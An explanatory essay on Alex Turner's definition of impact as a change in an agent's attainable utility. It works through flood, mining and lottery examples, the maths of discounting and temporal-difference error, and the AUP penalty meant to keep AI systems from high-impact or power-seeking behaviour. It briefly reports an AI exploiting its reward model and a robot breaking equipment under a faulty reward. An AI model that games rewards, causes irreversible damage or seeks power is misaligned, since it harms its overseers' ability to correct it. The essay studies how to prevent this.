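# Why Impact Depends on the Agent When It Is Defined as a Change in Attainable Utility

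## Impact as a change in what an agent can achieve

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, one definition of an event's impact is the change it makes in how well an agent can achieve its goals. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or a machine. Alex Turner, who developed the definition as a graduate student at Oregon State University, illustrates it with a forest that the ocean submerges. The same flood lowers a deer's chances of surviving there and raises a fish's.

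We therefore have to name an agent before we can state the flood's impact in this sense, whereas the depth of the water is the same for every animal in the forest. Because the size and even the sign of the impact depend on the agent, it is unclear whether impact is a fact about the flood or only about the deer and the fish. This matters in practice because researchers have proposed building this kind of measure into AI systems to limit what those systems do.

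### Why AI researchers wanted a measure of impact

Many AI systems learn from a reward function, a rule by which the designers score what the system does. The system searches for behaviour that scores well, so a mistake in the rule can produce strange results. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) mentions a system that volleyed a Pong ball indefinitely because this exploited the model that predicted its reward. That behaviour was harmless, but the paper's main example is a robotic factory assistant whose faulty reward function leads it to break expensive equipment. The equipment stays broken even if the designers correct the function immediately.

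With a good measure of impact, designers could keep a system's impact small while it does its task, without first having to write down everything they care about. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner wrote that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent AI agent's behaviour with human interests, so he investigated whether people could build smart agents with limited impact in the meantime.

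Turner at first thought of the impact an AI should keep small as "effects on the world". *Towards a New Impact Measure*, his 2018 proposal, describes the problems with this idea. An AI that penalises itself for all such effects has an incentive to stop everyone else from producing them, but if it disregards other agents' effects, it has an incentive to get those agents to produce them on its behalf. Turner instead started from "bad impact", which one might intuitively define as a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals. Dropping the word "bad" makes impact any change in that ability.

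Turner's definition agrees with some ordinary judgements. Making one paperclip has little impact because it leaves nearly all of one's energy available for other things, while turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact because it uses up energy that can't be recovered. Gains also count as impact. A machine that invents powerful, widely applicable optimisation algorithms has a large impact, even if it damages nothing, because it can then better pursue almost any goal.

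The 2018 post combined this idea with an intricate formula for applying it, and Turner came to think that few readers had understood the idea. He started over in *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of essays he posted as TurnTrout in 2019 and 2020. The essays first cover why some things seem like big deals to people, then how agents affect one another, and only then penalties for AI systems.

He has since become less hopeful about those penalties. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined that researchers had built a reliable knob for how much impact an advanced AI is allowed to have. He argued that competing firms would each be tempted to turn the knob up a little more, and he expected someone to turn it too far. Other researchers still use the underlying method, for example in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

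### States, policies and values

Turner and his co-authors state the idea in the language of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A simplified version of the flood can illustrate each term.

A **state** is the situation at one moment, such as the deer standing on the valley floor while the water rises. An **action** is something the agent can do in that state, here grazing or climbing to a ridge. The **reward** is the score for a single step. If the goal is survival, the deer might receive 1 for each day it is alive and 0 for each day after it dies. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "graze on dry ground and climb when the water rises".

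The **discount factor**, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a day alive tomorrow counts for 0.9 of a day alive today, and the day after that for 0.81. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation, in which the agent has a chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step of passing permanently into a "death" state without reward. For the deer, this would be a one-in-ten risk each day of dying from some other cause.

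Suppose the deer follows one policy from now on. The discounted rewards it can expect to collect, added together, are the value of that policy, written $V^\pi$. The **optimal value** of a state $s$ is the highest value that any available policy $\pi$ achieves from there:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s)$$

If the ridge has food and stays dry, climbing when the water rises has a value of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. On the second reading of the discount factor, this is ten expected days of life. Always grazing has a value of 1, because the deer lives one day before it drowns. $V^*$ is still 10, because it is the value of the best policy.

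The **optimal action value**, $Q^*(s,a)$, answers a slightly different question: how well can the agent do if it takes action $a$ now and behaves as well as possible afterwards? It is the immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state $s'$, averaged over the states that might come next:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

This comes to $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ for climbing. For grazing it comes to $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, because the deer drowns before the next day. The optimal value of a state always equals the optimal value of the best action in it. These are the standard definitions in reinforcement learning, and *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) and *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) both use them.

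### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues also call the optimal value **attainable utility**. It is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted as above, that an agent would get for a given goal if it pursued that goal as well as it could from its present situation. **Impact** is the change in attainable utility.

In the 2018 post, Turner distinguishes how many dollars a person has from how many additional dollars she could get within a year if she acted optimally. Attainable utility resembles the second amount. Losing a professional licence leaves her bank balance unchanged but may sharply reduce how much more she could get.

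Once the flood covers both the valley and the ridge, no policy keeps the deer alive, so its attainable utility for survival falls from 10 to 0, an impact of −10. A fish stranded among the trees before the flood had an attainable utility of 0. If it can then live in the flooded forest under the same daily odds, its attainable utility rises to 10, an impact of +10. The two impacts can differ because each is calculated from a different agent's values.

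The optimal value is an idealisation, since real animals and people often don't follow the best policy. People also react to what they believe they can achieve, and Turner leaves open how a real reasoner forms those beliefs.

### An account of feelings and a penalty for machines

Turner first uses the definition to explain why some events feel important. He claims that people feel impacted when they change their beliefs about how well they can get what they want. In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, the essay in the sequence that presents this claim, he stressed that he was describing how people react and had not yet addressed how an AI should behave.

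One reader tested the claim with a taxi driver who has no preference among destinations. When a passenger announces an address, the driver's plans for the next half hour change completely, and the reader thought this should count as impact. Turner answered that the driver's attainable utility is the same as before, so the driver has only learned something. Another reader imagined a distant alien planet on which joy and suffering exactly cancel out by the reader's own moral standards. News that the planet has been vaporised changes neither the reader's expected utility nor the best thing to do. The reader said the news still feels like a big deal, but it did not feel that way to Turner.

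This disagreement is hard to settle because each side is reporting its own feelings. Turner also reported that the intuitions had carried over to the 20 or so people he had shown the first part of the sequence, but that is thin support for a claim about people in general. He agreed with a reader who suspected that the claim was tautological, but replied that it was a useful corrective because almost all earlier writing on impact had discussed vases and world states without acknowledging that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

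The other use is in engineering. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method that penalises an AI for actions that change its own ability to achieve auxiliary goals, which are goals it has not been told to pursue. The method is judged by whether the AI behaves well, not by anyone's feelings.

AUP also changes whose attainable utility is measured, using the robot's where Turner's explanation of why a person finds an event important uses that person's. Turner made this substitution openly in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, because measuring what humanity can attain seemed complicated and he found that using the machine's own attainable utilities as a proxy gave more desirable behaviour. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, questioned the substitution with the case of a robot that breaks a vase. The owner, who can no longer put the vase on her table, seems to lose more than the robot does.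 Turner agreed that much of the reason for the substitution was practical, since it is hard to specify which actions a human can take.

Even if the explanation of human feelings is correct, the penalty could still fail. If impact depends on the agent, a small impact on the robot's abilities does not guarantee a small impact on the owner's. Justifying the penalty requires a separate argument that the two impacts are correlated.

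### Before and after, acting and doing nothing

Measuring a change in an agent's attainable utility requires a baseline, which is the situation used for comparison. The choice of baseline can alter the measured impact.

When people react to an event, the natural baseline is usually the moment before it, so the impact is $V^*(\text{after}) - V^*(\text{before})$. For an AI choosing what to do, Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing, represented by a "no-op" action, $\varnothing$. The difference for each auxiliary goal is $Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)$, and the penalty depends on its absolute value.

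The two comparisons can give very different results for the deer on the valley floor. Its attainable utility was 10 before the water began to rise, and it is still 10 while the water is rising and the ridge is within reach. By the first comparison, the rise has had no impact so far. If grazing counts as doing nothing, climbing has an impact of 9 by the second comparison, because climbing is worth 10 and grazing is worth 1. This is true even though climbing leaves the deer no better off than it was the day before. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines, so a statement about impact is incomplete unless it specifies both the agent and the baseline.

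For machines, Turner and his colleagues avoid using the starting state as a baseline because the penalty can then fall on changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. They instead have the AI compare acting with not acting. The hands move in both cases, so their movement adds nothing to the penalty. The AI repeats this comparison at every step, starting from the world as its earlier actions have left it.

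An agent cannot always do nothing, however. In the interview, Turner described an environment shaped like a branching tree, in which the agent must move forward at each step and every move closes off some branches. Somebody then has to decide what counts as the default, or no-op. Turner said he did not yet fully understand what makes a good no-op.

### What makes impact differ between agents

According to Turner, the impact of an event depends on the agent's capabilities, goals, vantage point and knowledge. The flood illustrates each in turn. A bird that can fly to the next forest loses less than the deer does. An agent that wants only a large stretch of open water may gain from the flood. A deer two valleys away may lose nothing. A deer that has never discovered the path to the ridge may believe it can't escape when it still can.

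Capability is the main subject here. Agents with different goals unsurprisingly care about different events. Less obviously, impact can differ between agents who have the same goal, location and knowledge, only because one of them can do more. Capability also raises a special difficulty for AI, because a machine's abilities can grow while it is in use.

Moral philosophers already use the term "agent-relative" for certain reasons for action, so applying it to impact of this kind could cause confusion. Thomas Nagel first distinguished "objective" from "subjective" reasons and later adopted Derek Parfit's terms, "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative". *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Distinction* (2018) includes Nagel's example of murder. If murder is bad in an agent-neutral sense, everyone has a reason to minimise the total number of murders, which in some circumstances might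 mean murdering a few people to prevent the murder of many. If it is instead wrong in an agent-relative sense, each person must refrain from murder, but nothing follows directly about preventing murders by others. On the paper's own account, a reason is agent-relative when it contains an essential reference to the agent whose reason it is.

Philosophers disagree about how to draw the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reasons for Action* separates three main ways they have done so. According to *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, they also disagree about whether to apply the distinction to reasons, values, rules or whole moral theories. But these disputes are all about what people should do or value, and Turner's definition only yields a number. The impact of the flood on the deer is −10 whether or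 not anyone has a reason to rescue the deer, and someone who believes that all moral reasons are agent-neutral can accept that figure.

The flood example does not isolate the effect of capability, because the deer and the fish differ in their goals as well as their bodies. The deer's goal is that the deer survives, and the fish's goal is that the fish survives. These goals have the same form, but each refers to a different animal. A better example would give two agents the same goal, one that refers to neither of them, such as getting ore out of a hill, and let only their abilities differ.

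## Why one event matters differently to a weak and a strong agent

Turner's essays on impact briefly discuss mining. If the hills near a settlement are rich in ore that the settlers' equipment can't reach, the ore doesn't help them until later. Settlers with better equipment would benefit right away, even if both groups want ore equally.

The valley below is an invented example that develops this remark. Neither its figures nor the derivations based on it come from Turner's work.

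### Two miners in one valley

A Walker and a Driller each want to bring as much ore as possible to the road by the end of the season. Each tonne earns a reward of 1, and for now a later tonne counts as much as an earlier one. The Walker has hand tools, and the Driller has the same tools plus a power drill and a truck tall enough to ford the river, so the Driller can do everything the Walker can. Both know the valley well, and each works there alone, so neither takes ore from the other.

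At first there are 2 tonnes of loose ore on the near side of the river, where the road is, and 8 tonnes on the far side. A bridge joins the two sides. Either miner can collect all the loose ore, so each has an attainable utility of 10.

A landslide then exposes a deep vein in hard rock. The Driller can now get 100, but the Walker can still get only 10 because its tools can't cut the rock.

Suppose that instead of the landslide, the bridge falls. The Walker can reach only the 2 tonnes on the near side, but the Driller fords the river and still gets 10.

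Finally, suppose that the landslide has happened, the bridge is standing, and someone leaves a spare drill by the road. The Walker can pick it up and work the vein, which raises the Walker's attainable utility from 10 to 100. The Driller already had a drill and stays at 100.

| Event | Walker | Impact on Walker | Driller | Impact on Driller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide exposes the vein | 10 → 10 | 0 | 10 → 100 | +90 |
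| Bridge falls | 10 → 2 | −8 | 10 → 10 | 0 |
| Spare drill appears after the landslide | 10 → 100 | +90 | 100 → 100 | 0 |

The landslide moves the same rock regardless of which miner is in the valley, but it has a large impact on one miner and none on the other.

The impact of each event also depends on the order in which they happen. If the spare drill had appeared before the landslide, it would have been useless to the Walker, and the landslide would then have raised the Walker's attainable utility by 90. Together the two events raise it by 90 in either order, but the whole gain is attributed to the second event. This is what Turner means by "until later". The exposed vein has no impact on the Walker by itself, but it makes a later drill valuable.

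### Capability as a set of policies

We can describe an agent's capability as the set of policies open to it, written $\Pi_A$ for an agent $A$. The agent's attainable utility in state $s$ is the value of the best policy in that set:

$$V(A,s)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_A}V^{\pi}(s)$$

If an event changes the state from $s$ to $s'$, its impact on $A$ is $V(A,s')-V(A,s)$. The agent's goal determines how much each policy is worth, and its capability determines which policies are available to it. After the landslide, drilling the vein is worth 100, but only the Driller can do it.

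Computer scientists used sets of this kind well before Turner's work. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define the set $Feasible(M)$, which contains every pattern of behaviour that some program can produce on a machine $M$. They observe that a perfectly rational chess player is outside this set for an ordinary computer under tournament rules, because the computer would run out of time before finding the best move. The set therefore reflects limits on thinking as well as on tools. Their alternative to perfect rationality is bounded optimality, a standard met by the best program that the machine can run.

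Turner and his co-authors met the same problem when they defined POWER, a measure of an agent's average ability to achieve goals drawn from a distribution. The main definition assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy. In an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out that some policy has a person choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery. In a short talk published on LessWrong as TurnTrout, Turner described a person about to be shot by a dozen soldiers. He thought some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone watching. If so, the person's optimal value is still high, although no human could find those twitches.

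The appendix replaces the optimal policy with a function called "pol", which takes a goal and a discount factor and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows about. In its example, an agent in the left-hand state can easily reach either of two endings. In the right-hand state, the agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions and there are three endings. One action leads to the first ending, one to the second, and all the others to the third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the first two.

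Suppose the reward at each ending is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that knows every action can expect 2/3 from the left, the average of the higher of two such numbers, and 3/4 from the right. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions can also expect 2/3 from the left, but only 1/2 from the right. Moving from left to right therefore has an average impact of +1/12 on the first agent and −1/6 on the second. Turner and colleagues do not calculate these impacts, but the figures follow from the example. The agents have the same range of goals, so the move helps the first and harms the second only because the first knows more of the available actions.

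Treating capability as a set of policies makes the formula simple, but someone still has to decide which policies belong in the set. When TurnTrout gave his talk, Ben Pace objected that the definition relied heavily on "attainability", since he knew of no good way to define which solutions a human can find. TurnTrout suggested limiting how much experience the agent has, or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet. The objection is serious for people and complex AI systems, but it matters less in the valley example, where it is clear whether a hand tool can cut the rock.

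Daniel Filan asked about another assumption, that an agent's goal can be separated from the rest of the agent. A system trained to play Atari games may have no separate component where a researcher could insert a new goal, so it is unclear what the same system would achieve with a different one. Turner agreed that this would be a worry for anyone implementing the idea, but considered the separation a useful abstraction. Comparing a weak and a strong agent with the same goal depends on that abstraction.

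### Why a stronger agent can feel a smaller impact

Call agent $B$ at least as capable as agent $A$ if every policy open to $A$ is also open to $B$, or $\Pi_A\subseteq\Pi_B$. Then in every state $s$:

$$V(A,s)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_A}V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_B}V^{\pi}(s)=V(B,s)$$

$B$ can follow whatever policy is best for $A$, so $B$ can attain at least as much utility as $A$. More capability therefore never lowers attainable utility in any state.

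Impact does not follow the same rule, because it is a difference between two states. Let $G(s)=V(B,s)-V(A,s)$ be the stronger agent's lead in state $s$, which the proof shows is never negative. Subtracting the impact on $A$ from the impact on $B$ gives:

$$\left[V(B,s')-V(B,s)\right]-\left[V(A,s')-V(A,s)\right]=G(s')-G(s)$$

An event is better for the stronger agent than for the weaker one if it widens the stronger agent's lead, and worse if it narrows that lead. The landslide widens the Driller's lead from 0 to 90, so the Driller gains 90 more than the Walker. The spare drill brings the lead back to 0, so the Driller gains 90 less than the Walker. The bridge collapse widens the lead from 0 to 8 by hurting the Walker, so the size of the impact is smaller for the Driller.

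The two impacts can have opposite signs. Suppose the valley has no spare drill and, after the first landslide, a second one buries the vein and washes another 10 tonnes of loose ore down to the road. The Walker's attainable utility rises from 10 to 20 and the Driller's falls from 100 to 20, so the impact is +10 on the Walker and −80 on the Driller.

Knowing that $B$ is at least as capable as $A$ does not restrict the pair of impacts an event can have on them. For any two numbers $x$ and $y$, we can construct an event that has an impact of $x$ on $A$ and $y$ on $B$, as long as $B$ starts far enough ahead that it remains at least as capable as $A$ afterwards.

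The guarantee about attainable utility depends on a policy being worth the same whichever agent follows it. If a landowner closed the road to anyone who owned a drill, the Driller could no longer get the same result as the Walker by doing the same things. The guarantee also depends on the Driller being able to leave the heavy equipment behind when it would be a burden.

Weaker players can do better than stronger ones in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Russell and Subramanian note that if two players with unlimited reasoning ability play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium strategy. But Neyman's theorem shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if both players are sufficiently simple machines. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the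 proof applies when only one agent changes and everything else stays fixed, and here the opponent changes too.

Many pairs of agents also cannot be ranked by overall capability. If the valley contained a gorge that only people on foot could enter, and the Driller could not leave the truck, each miner would have some policies that the other lacked. Either could then have the higher attainable utility, depending on where the ore was.

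### When strength magnifies impact and when it shields

An event affects a strong agent more than a weak one when it changes options that only the strong agent can use. Exposing the vein is the clearest example, because it helps only someone who can drill. The same applies to losses. If a later slide buried the vein again and changed nothing else, the Driller's attainable utility would fall from 100 to 10, while the Walker's would stay at 10.

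Strength protects an agent from an event when the agent has a substitute for what the event takes away. If agent $B$ still has a policy worth $v$ after the event, it can attain at least $v$, so its loss is at most $V(B,s)-v$. When the bridge falls, the Driller can still reach all 10 tonnes by the ford, so its loss is $10-10=0$. The Walker's best remaining policy is worth 2, so its loss is 8.

A substitute protects an agent only if it is still usable after the same event. A flood that carried away the bridge might also make the river too deep for the truck, and then both miners' attainable utility would fall from 10 to 2. Counting an agent's options beforehand can therefore overstate how well protected the agent is.

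Substitutes also make gains smaller. The spare drill has no impact on the Driller because it duplicates an ability the Driller already has, the same ability that increased the landslide's impact.

An event can have its greatest impact on an agent of middling capability. Figures from Russell and Subramanian can be used to illustrate this. They describe an automated mail sorter that must route each letter before the next one arrives. Separately, they show how a program's value depends on time, using three decision procedures with expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds respectively. They prove that with a fixed deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time.

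Suppose the time a sorter has for each letter falls from 8 seconds to 6 while it uses those procedures. This scenario and the calculation are not in their paper. An ordinary machine has to give up the best procedure, which takes it 7 seconds, so its attainable reward per letter falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A machine half as fast could finish only the simplest procedure before the change and still can, so it stays at 0.2. A machine twice as fast needs 3.5 seconds for the best procedure, so it stays at 0.7. The impact is −0.2 for the ordinary machine and 0 for the other two.

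To predict an event's impact on an agent, we need to know which policies the event affects and what else the agent could do. Ranking agents by how sensitive they are to events in general would therefore be a mistake.

### Where the standard model hides the agent

Reinforcement learning papers usually write optimal value as $V^*(s)$, with no symbol for the agent. In the model that Turner and colleagues use for POWER, every assignment of actions to states is an available policy, so the states and actions determine the policies. What looks like a description of the environment therefore includes facts about what the agent can do.

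To put the valley into this form, we must specify what happens when the vein is exposed and the agent chooses "drill". For the Driller, the action produces ore. For the Walker, we can either remove the action or specify that it does nothing. Either way, the two agents have different decision problems, even though the states and the reward are the same. The exposed vein then has an optimal value of 10 in one problem and 100 in the other. Leaving the agent out of the notation is harmless when studying one agent, but here it makes $V^*$ seem to depend only on the valley.

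Removing actions can't represent every limit on an agent's ability, which is one reason to describe ability as a set of policies. A novice may be able to perform every step of a complicated mining operation but not to carry out the whole plan. A policy set can exclude the plan while keeping each step available for other purposes.

The usual boundary between agent and environment hides the difference between the miners still further. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, counts anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and a person's muscles and skeleton. In the chapter's example of a robot that collects empty cans, the only states are the high and low charge levels of the robot's own battery. By this convention, the Driller's drill and the Walker's arms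 are both part of the environment, and the two miners could be identical decision-makers in different surroundings.

The chapter leaves open whether there is only one correct boundary. In one exercise, the reader considers whether a driver's actions begin at the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, the muscles, or the choice of destination. Choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary for a particular task.

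Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment can change the optimal values. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that plays a video game from a reduced version of the screen. We can treat the step that shrinks the image as part of the program or as part of the game, and the optimal values will generally differ. For a smaller example, suppose two situations occur equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. If the description distinguishes them, their optimal values are 1 and 0. If it merges them, the merged situation has a value of 0.5. A switch from the first situation to the second would have an impact of −1 under the first description, but would not appear as a change under the second.

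Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the chosen reference frame, which includes the boundary between the system and its surroundings. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or of the surroundings. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work.

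The definition of impact doesn't require us to accept that conclusion, and some changes of boundary don't affect the figures. If we treat the Driller's drill as part of the world, the state must record whether the miner has a drill, and the exposed vein is worth 100 to a miner with one and 10 to a miner without. The landslide still has an impact of 90 in the first case and 0 in the second, but we now describe the difference as one of circumstances rather than capability. The figures stay the same because the new description still distinguishes the situations before and after the landslide and leaves each miner the same courses of action. Jiang's merged description doesn't distinguish the two situations, so the impact disappears.

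### How far ahead the agent looks

Two agents with the same tools and the same desire for ore can still differ in how much they care about the future. Turner and colleagues represent this difference with the discount factor $\gamma$, which they treat as separate from both the environment and the reward function. The value of $\gamma$ can determine whether an event has any impact on an agent.

Suppose that instead of one season's supply, the valley has enough loose ore for a miner to collect 1 tonne a day indefinitely. This is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. After the landslide, the Driller can spend ten days cutting through to the vein without collecting anything, and then get 10 tonnes a day. The value of this plan is:

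$$\frac{10\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

Going for the vein is better when $10\gamma^{10}>1$, which holds when $\gamma$ is above about 0.794. A Driller with a lower discount factor keeps collecting loose ore, and the landslide has no impact.

| Discount factor | Value before | Value of going for the vein | Impact | Impact per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34.9 | +24.9 | +2.5 |
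| 0.99 | 100 | 904.4 | +804.4 | +8.0 |

The fourth column increases partly because a patient agent gives more weight to distant days, which makes all its totals larger. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ removes this effect and gives the equivalent steady gain in tonnes per day. The definition of POWER contains a similar factor because the totals otherwise tend to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The impact still rises after this correction. If we read the discount factor as a daily chance of survival, the Driller in the first row expects to live two days, so it has no use for a ten-day dig.

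A longer horizon can also make a loss relatively less important. If a storm stops all mining for five days, the miner loses a fraction $1-\gamma^5$ of the total value. That is 97% when $\gamma$ is 0.5, 41% when it is 0.9, and 5% when it is 0.99. The absolute loss rises from 1.9 to 4.9 over the same range, even though the fraction lost falls.

Patience only affects the value of policies that the agent can carry out. Without a drill, the Walker gains nothing from the exposed vein at any discount factor.

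## What the agent expected to be able to do

The figures for the Walker and the Driller describe what each miner could actually achieve, and in the example both knew the valley well. Real agents can be wrong about what they can achieve. Suppose the landslide exposes the vein while the Driller is asleep. The Driller's best policy is now worth 100 instead of 10, but the Driller doesn't find out until it sees the hillside in the morning.

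Turner uses beliefs to explain why events feel important, so under this explanation the impact occurs in the morning. A false report of a landslide would excite the Driller as much as a true one, and a real landslide that it never noticed would have no felt impact.

The difference between actual and believed ability causes problems for the whole definition. An agent with accurate beliefs should expect its gains and losses to cancel, and an agent that foresees everything is never impacted.

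### How people work out what they can achieve

Turner describes the calculation in "The Gears of Impact". Roughly, a person considers various plans and takes the value of the best one. If that plan fails, the person feels a loss, but may then notice that the next plan is nearly as good, and the feeling of impact disappears. If the Walker sees the bridge fall and remembers an hour later that there is a boat downstream, its believed attainable utility might go from 10 to 2 and back to 10, while its actual attainable utility stays at 10 throughout.

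Turner also warns against counting everything a person "could" do. A reader restated his example of a sad person with three options, giving each a probability and a value: moping and watching Netflix (90%, worth 1), texting an ex (6%, worth −500), and working (4%, worth 10). The reader asked whether losing one option would be a big deal.

Whether a broken phone has an impact on the person depends on how we value their options. The best option is worth 10, but weighting each option by its probability gives −28.7. If the phone breaks and the 6% probability shifts to moping, the weighted value rises to 1.36, a gain of about 30. The best option is still worth 10, so by that measure the broken phone has no impact.

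In his notes to the essay, Turner says that the attainable utility people use seems closer to a prediction of what they will do than to an optimal value. The two are equal for an agent that follows its best policy and knows that it will.

### Why expected gains and losses cancel

For the best action, $a^*$, the earlier formula for the value of an action becomes the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s)=R(s,a^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

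Moving everything to one side gives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a^*)+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)\right]=0$$

The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error. It is what the agent has just received, plus what it can still expect, minus what it expected a moment ago. Turner identifies felt impact with this quantity and calls the result conservation of expected attainable utility. Intuitively, an agent that expects to be more optimistic tomorrow should already be more optimistic today.

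The reward has to be in the formula because collecting a reward uses it up. If the Walker carries 1 of its 10 tonnes to the road, it can get only 9 more. Everything has gone to plan, yet the plain difference in value is −1, while the TD error is $1+9-10=0$. The two calculations agree for the valley table because none of its events involved collecting ore, and later ore counted as much as earlier ore.

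Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already proposed the TD error as a measure of an agent's happiness, leaving aside whether the agent consciously experiences anything. They prove that the expected error is zero for any policy, as long as the agent correctly values the policy it is following. If the agent instead values each state by the best policy available, its expected error is zero when it follows that policy and zero or less when it follows another. For example, the deer that grazes while the water rises has an error of $1+0.9\times0-10=-9$.

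They also distinguish luck from pessimism, which means having expectations that are too low. In their example, Mary is relaxed on a budget flight when an attendant gives her a free drink. She then hears over the intercom that the engines have failed, and this bad news far outweighs the drink. If she had been sure all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would have changed little and she would have been pleased about the drink. When an agent's beliefs are accurate, only luck can surprise it, and luck averages out.

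The evidence that people's feelings follow this formula is weak. Daswani and Leike tested it on data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 participants chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly reported how happy they were. The formula's average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up the rewards. They call the analysis inconclusive because the expected reward was close to zero, which made surprise almost the same as reward. The experiment does little to justify Turner's 95% credence in his theory of how people feel impacted.

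### A lottery ticket

Suppose an agent holds a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying 100. Before the draw, the ticket is worth $0.01\times100=1$. Winning has an impact of $100-1=+99$, and losing has an impact of $0-1=-1$. The mean is:

$$0.01\times99+0.99\times(-1)=0$$

If 100 agents hold one ticket each, the winner's gain of 99 exactly balances the other agents' losses of 1.

Now suppose the agent already knew which ticket would win. Its own ticket was worth either 100 or 0 to it before the draw, and is worth the same amount afterward. The draw has no impact on this agent, even if it wins the 100.

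Daswani and Leike use the same reasoning to explain why people tend to return to their usual level of happiness after a major event. Most of the studies they mention, including research on lottery winners and accident victims, found this pattern. On their account, people learn to predict their new circumstances correctly, so the rewards stop being surprising. They concede that this doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others.

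### How prediction reduces impact

The landslide works like the lottery if the Driller can assign it a probability $p$. If the Driller also loses nothing by waiting to see what happens, its attainable utility beforehand is $10+90p$.

| Probability of a landslide | Attainable utility beforehand | Impact if it happens | Impact if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 19 | +81 | −9 |
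| 0.9 | 91 | +9 | −81 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | – |

The earlier figure of +90 appears in the first row, where the Driller has not allowed for a landslide at all. The landslide would have no impact on a Driller that was certain it was coming, even though it would expose just as much ore. The Walker can't use the vein, so the impact on the Walker is zero in every row.

Events have less impact on a better forecaster on average, but a particular event can have more. Suppose a lottery official truthfully announces which half of the tickets contains the winner. An agent whose ticket is in that half now has a 1 in 50 chance, so its ticket is worth 2 and losing has an impact of −2. For an agent that didn't hear the announcement, losing has an impact of −1. Averaged over all the possibilities, however, hearing the announcement reduces the size of the impact at the draw from 1.98 to 1.96.

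The announcement also has an impact, because it raises the ticket's value from 1 to 2 or lowers it to 0. If we square each impact before averaging, the announcement contributes 1 and the draw contributes 98. Without the announcement, the draw contributes 99. By this measure, advance information moves impact earlier without reducing the total. Only an agent that had the information from the beginning avoids the impact altogether.

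In a deterministic world, each action in a given state has only one possible result. An agent that knows this world completely and follows an optimal policy therefore has a TD error of zero at every step, so nothing impacts it under this definition. No real agent has such complete knowledge and an optimal policy, but a definition of impact meant for very capable machines should still work as they get closer to having both.

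### The power an agent "always had"

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in issue 91 of his digest of the field, the *Alignment Newsletter*. Turner had been considering penalising an AI for becoming more able to achieve its goal, so that it would pursue the goal without gaining power. Shah objected that impact, as the sequence defined it, occurs only when an agent's beliefs change, and that an optimal agent's beliefs don't change in a deterministic environment. A penalty on this kind of impact would therefore never apply to such an agent.

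Turner replied that the problem extends to worlds that involve chance, because impact is still zero in expectation. He then applied the argument to power, asking what we are comparing against when we think an agent is gaining power. In a sense, the agent "always had" that power, and we have only just realised it.

The Driller's ten-day dig illustrates this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the exposed vein is worth 34.9 to a Driller about to start digging. Ten days later, the Driller reaches the ore and can collect 10 tonnes a day, which is worth 100. Its attainable utility rose only because the ore was getting closer in time. The Driller had planned each day of the dig, and its TD error was zero on all of them, though someone watching would say it had become much more powerful.

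This made Turner more pessimistic about finding a clean formalisation of "don't gain power". He still thought his formal definition of power was correct, but suspected that people use a possibly inelegant rule of thumb to judge whether someone else is gaining power. Shah agreed.

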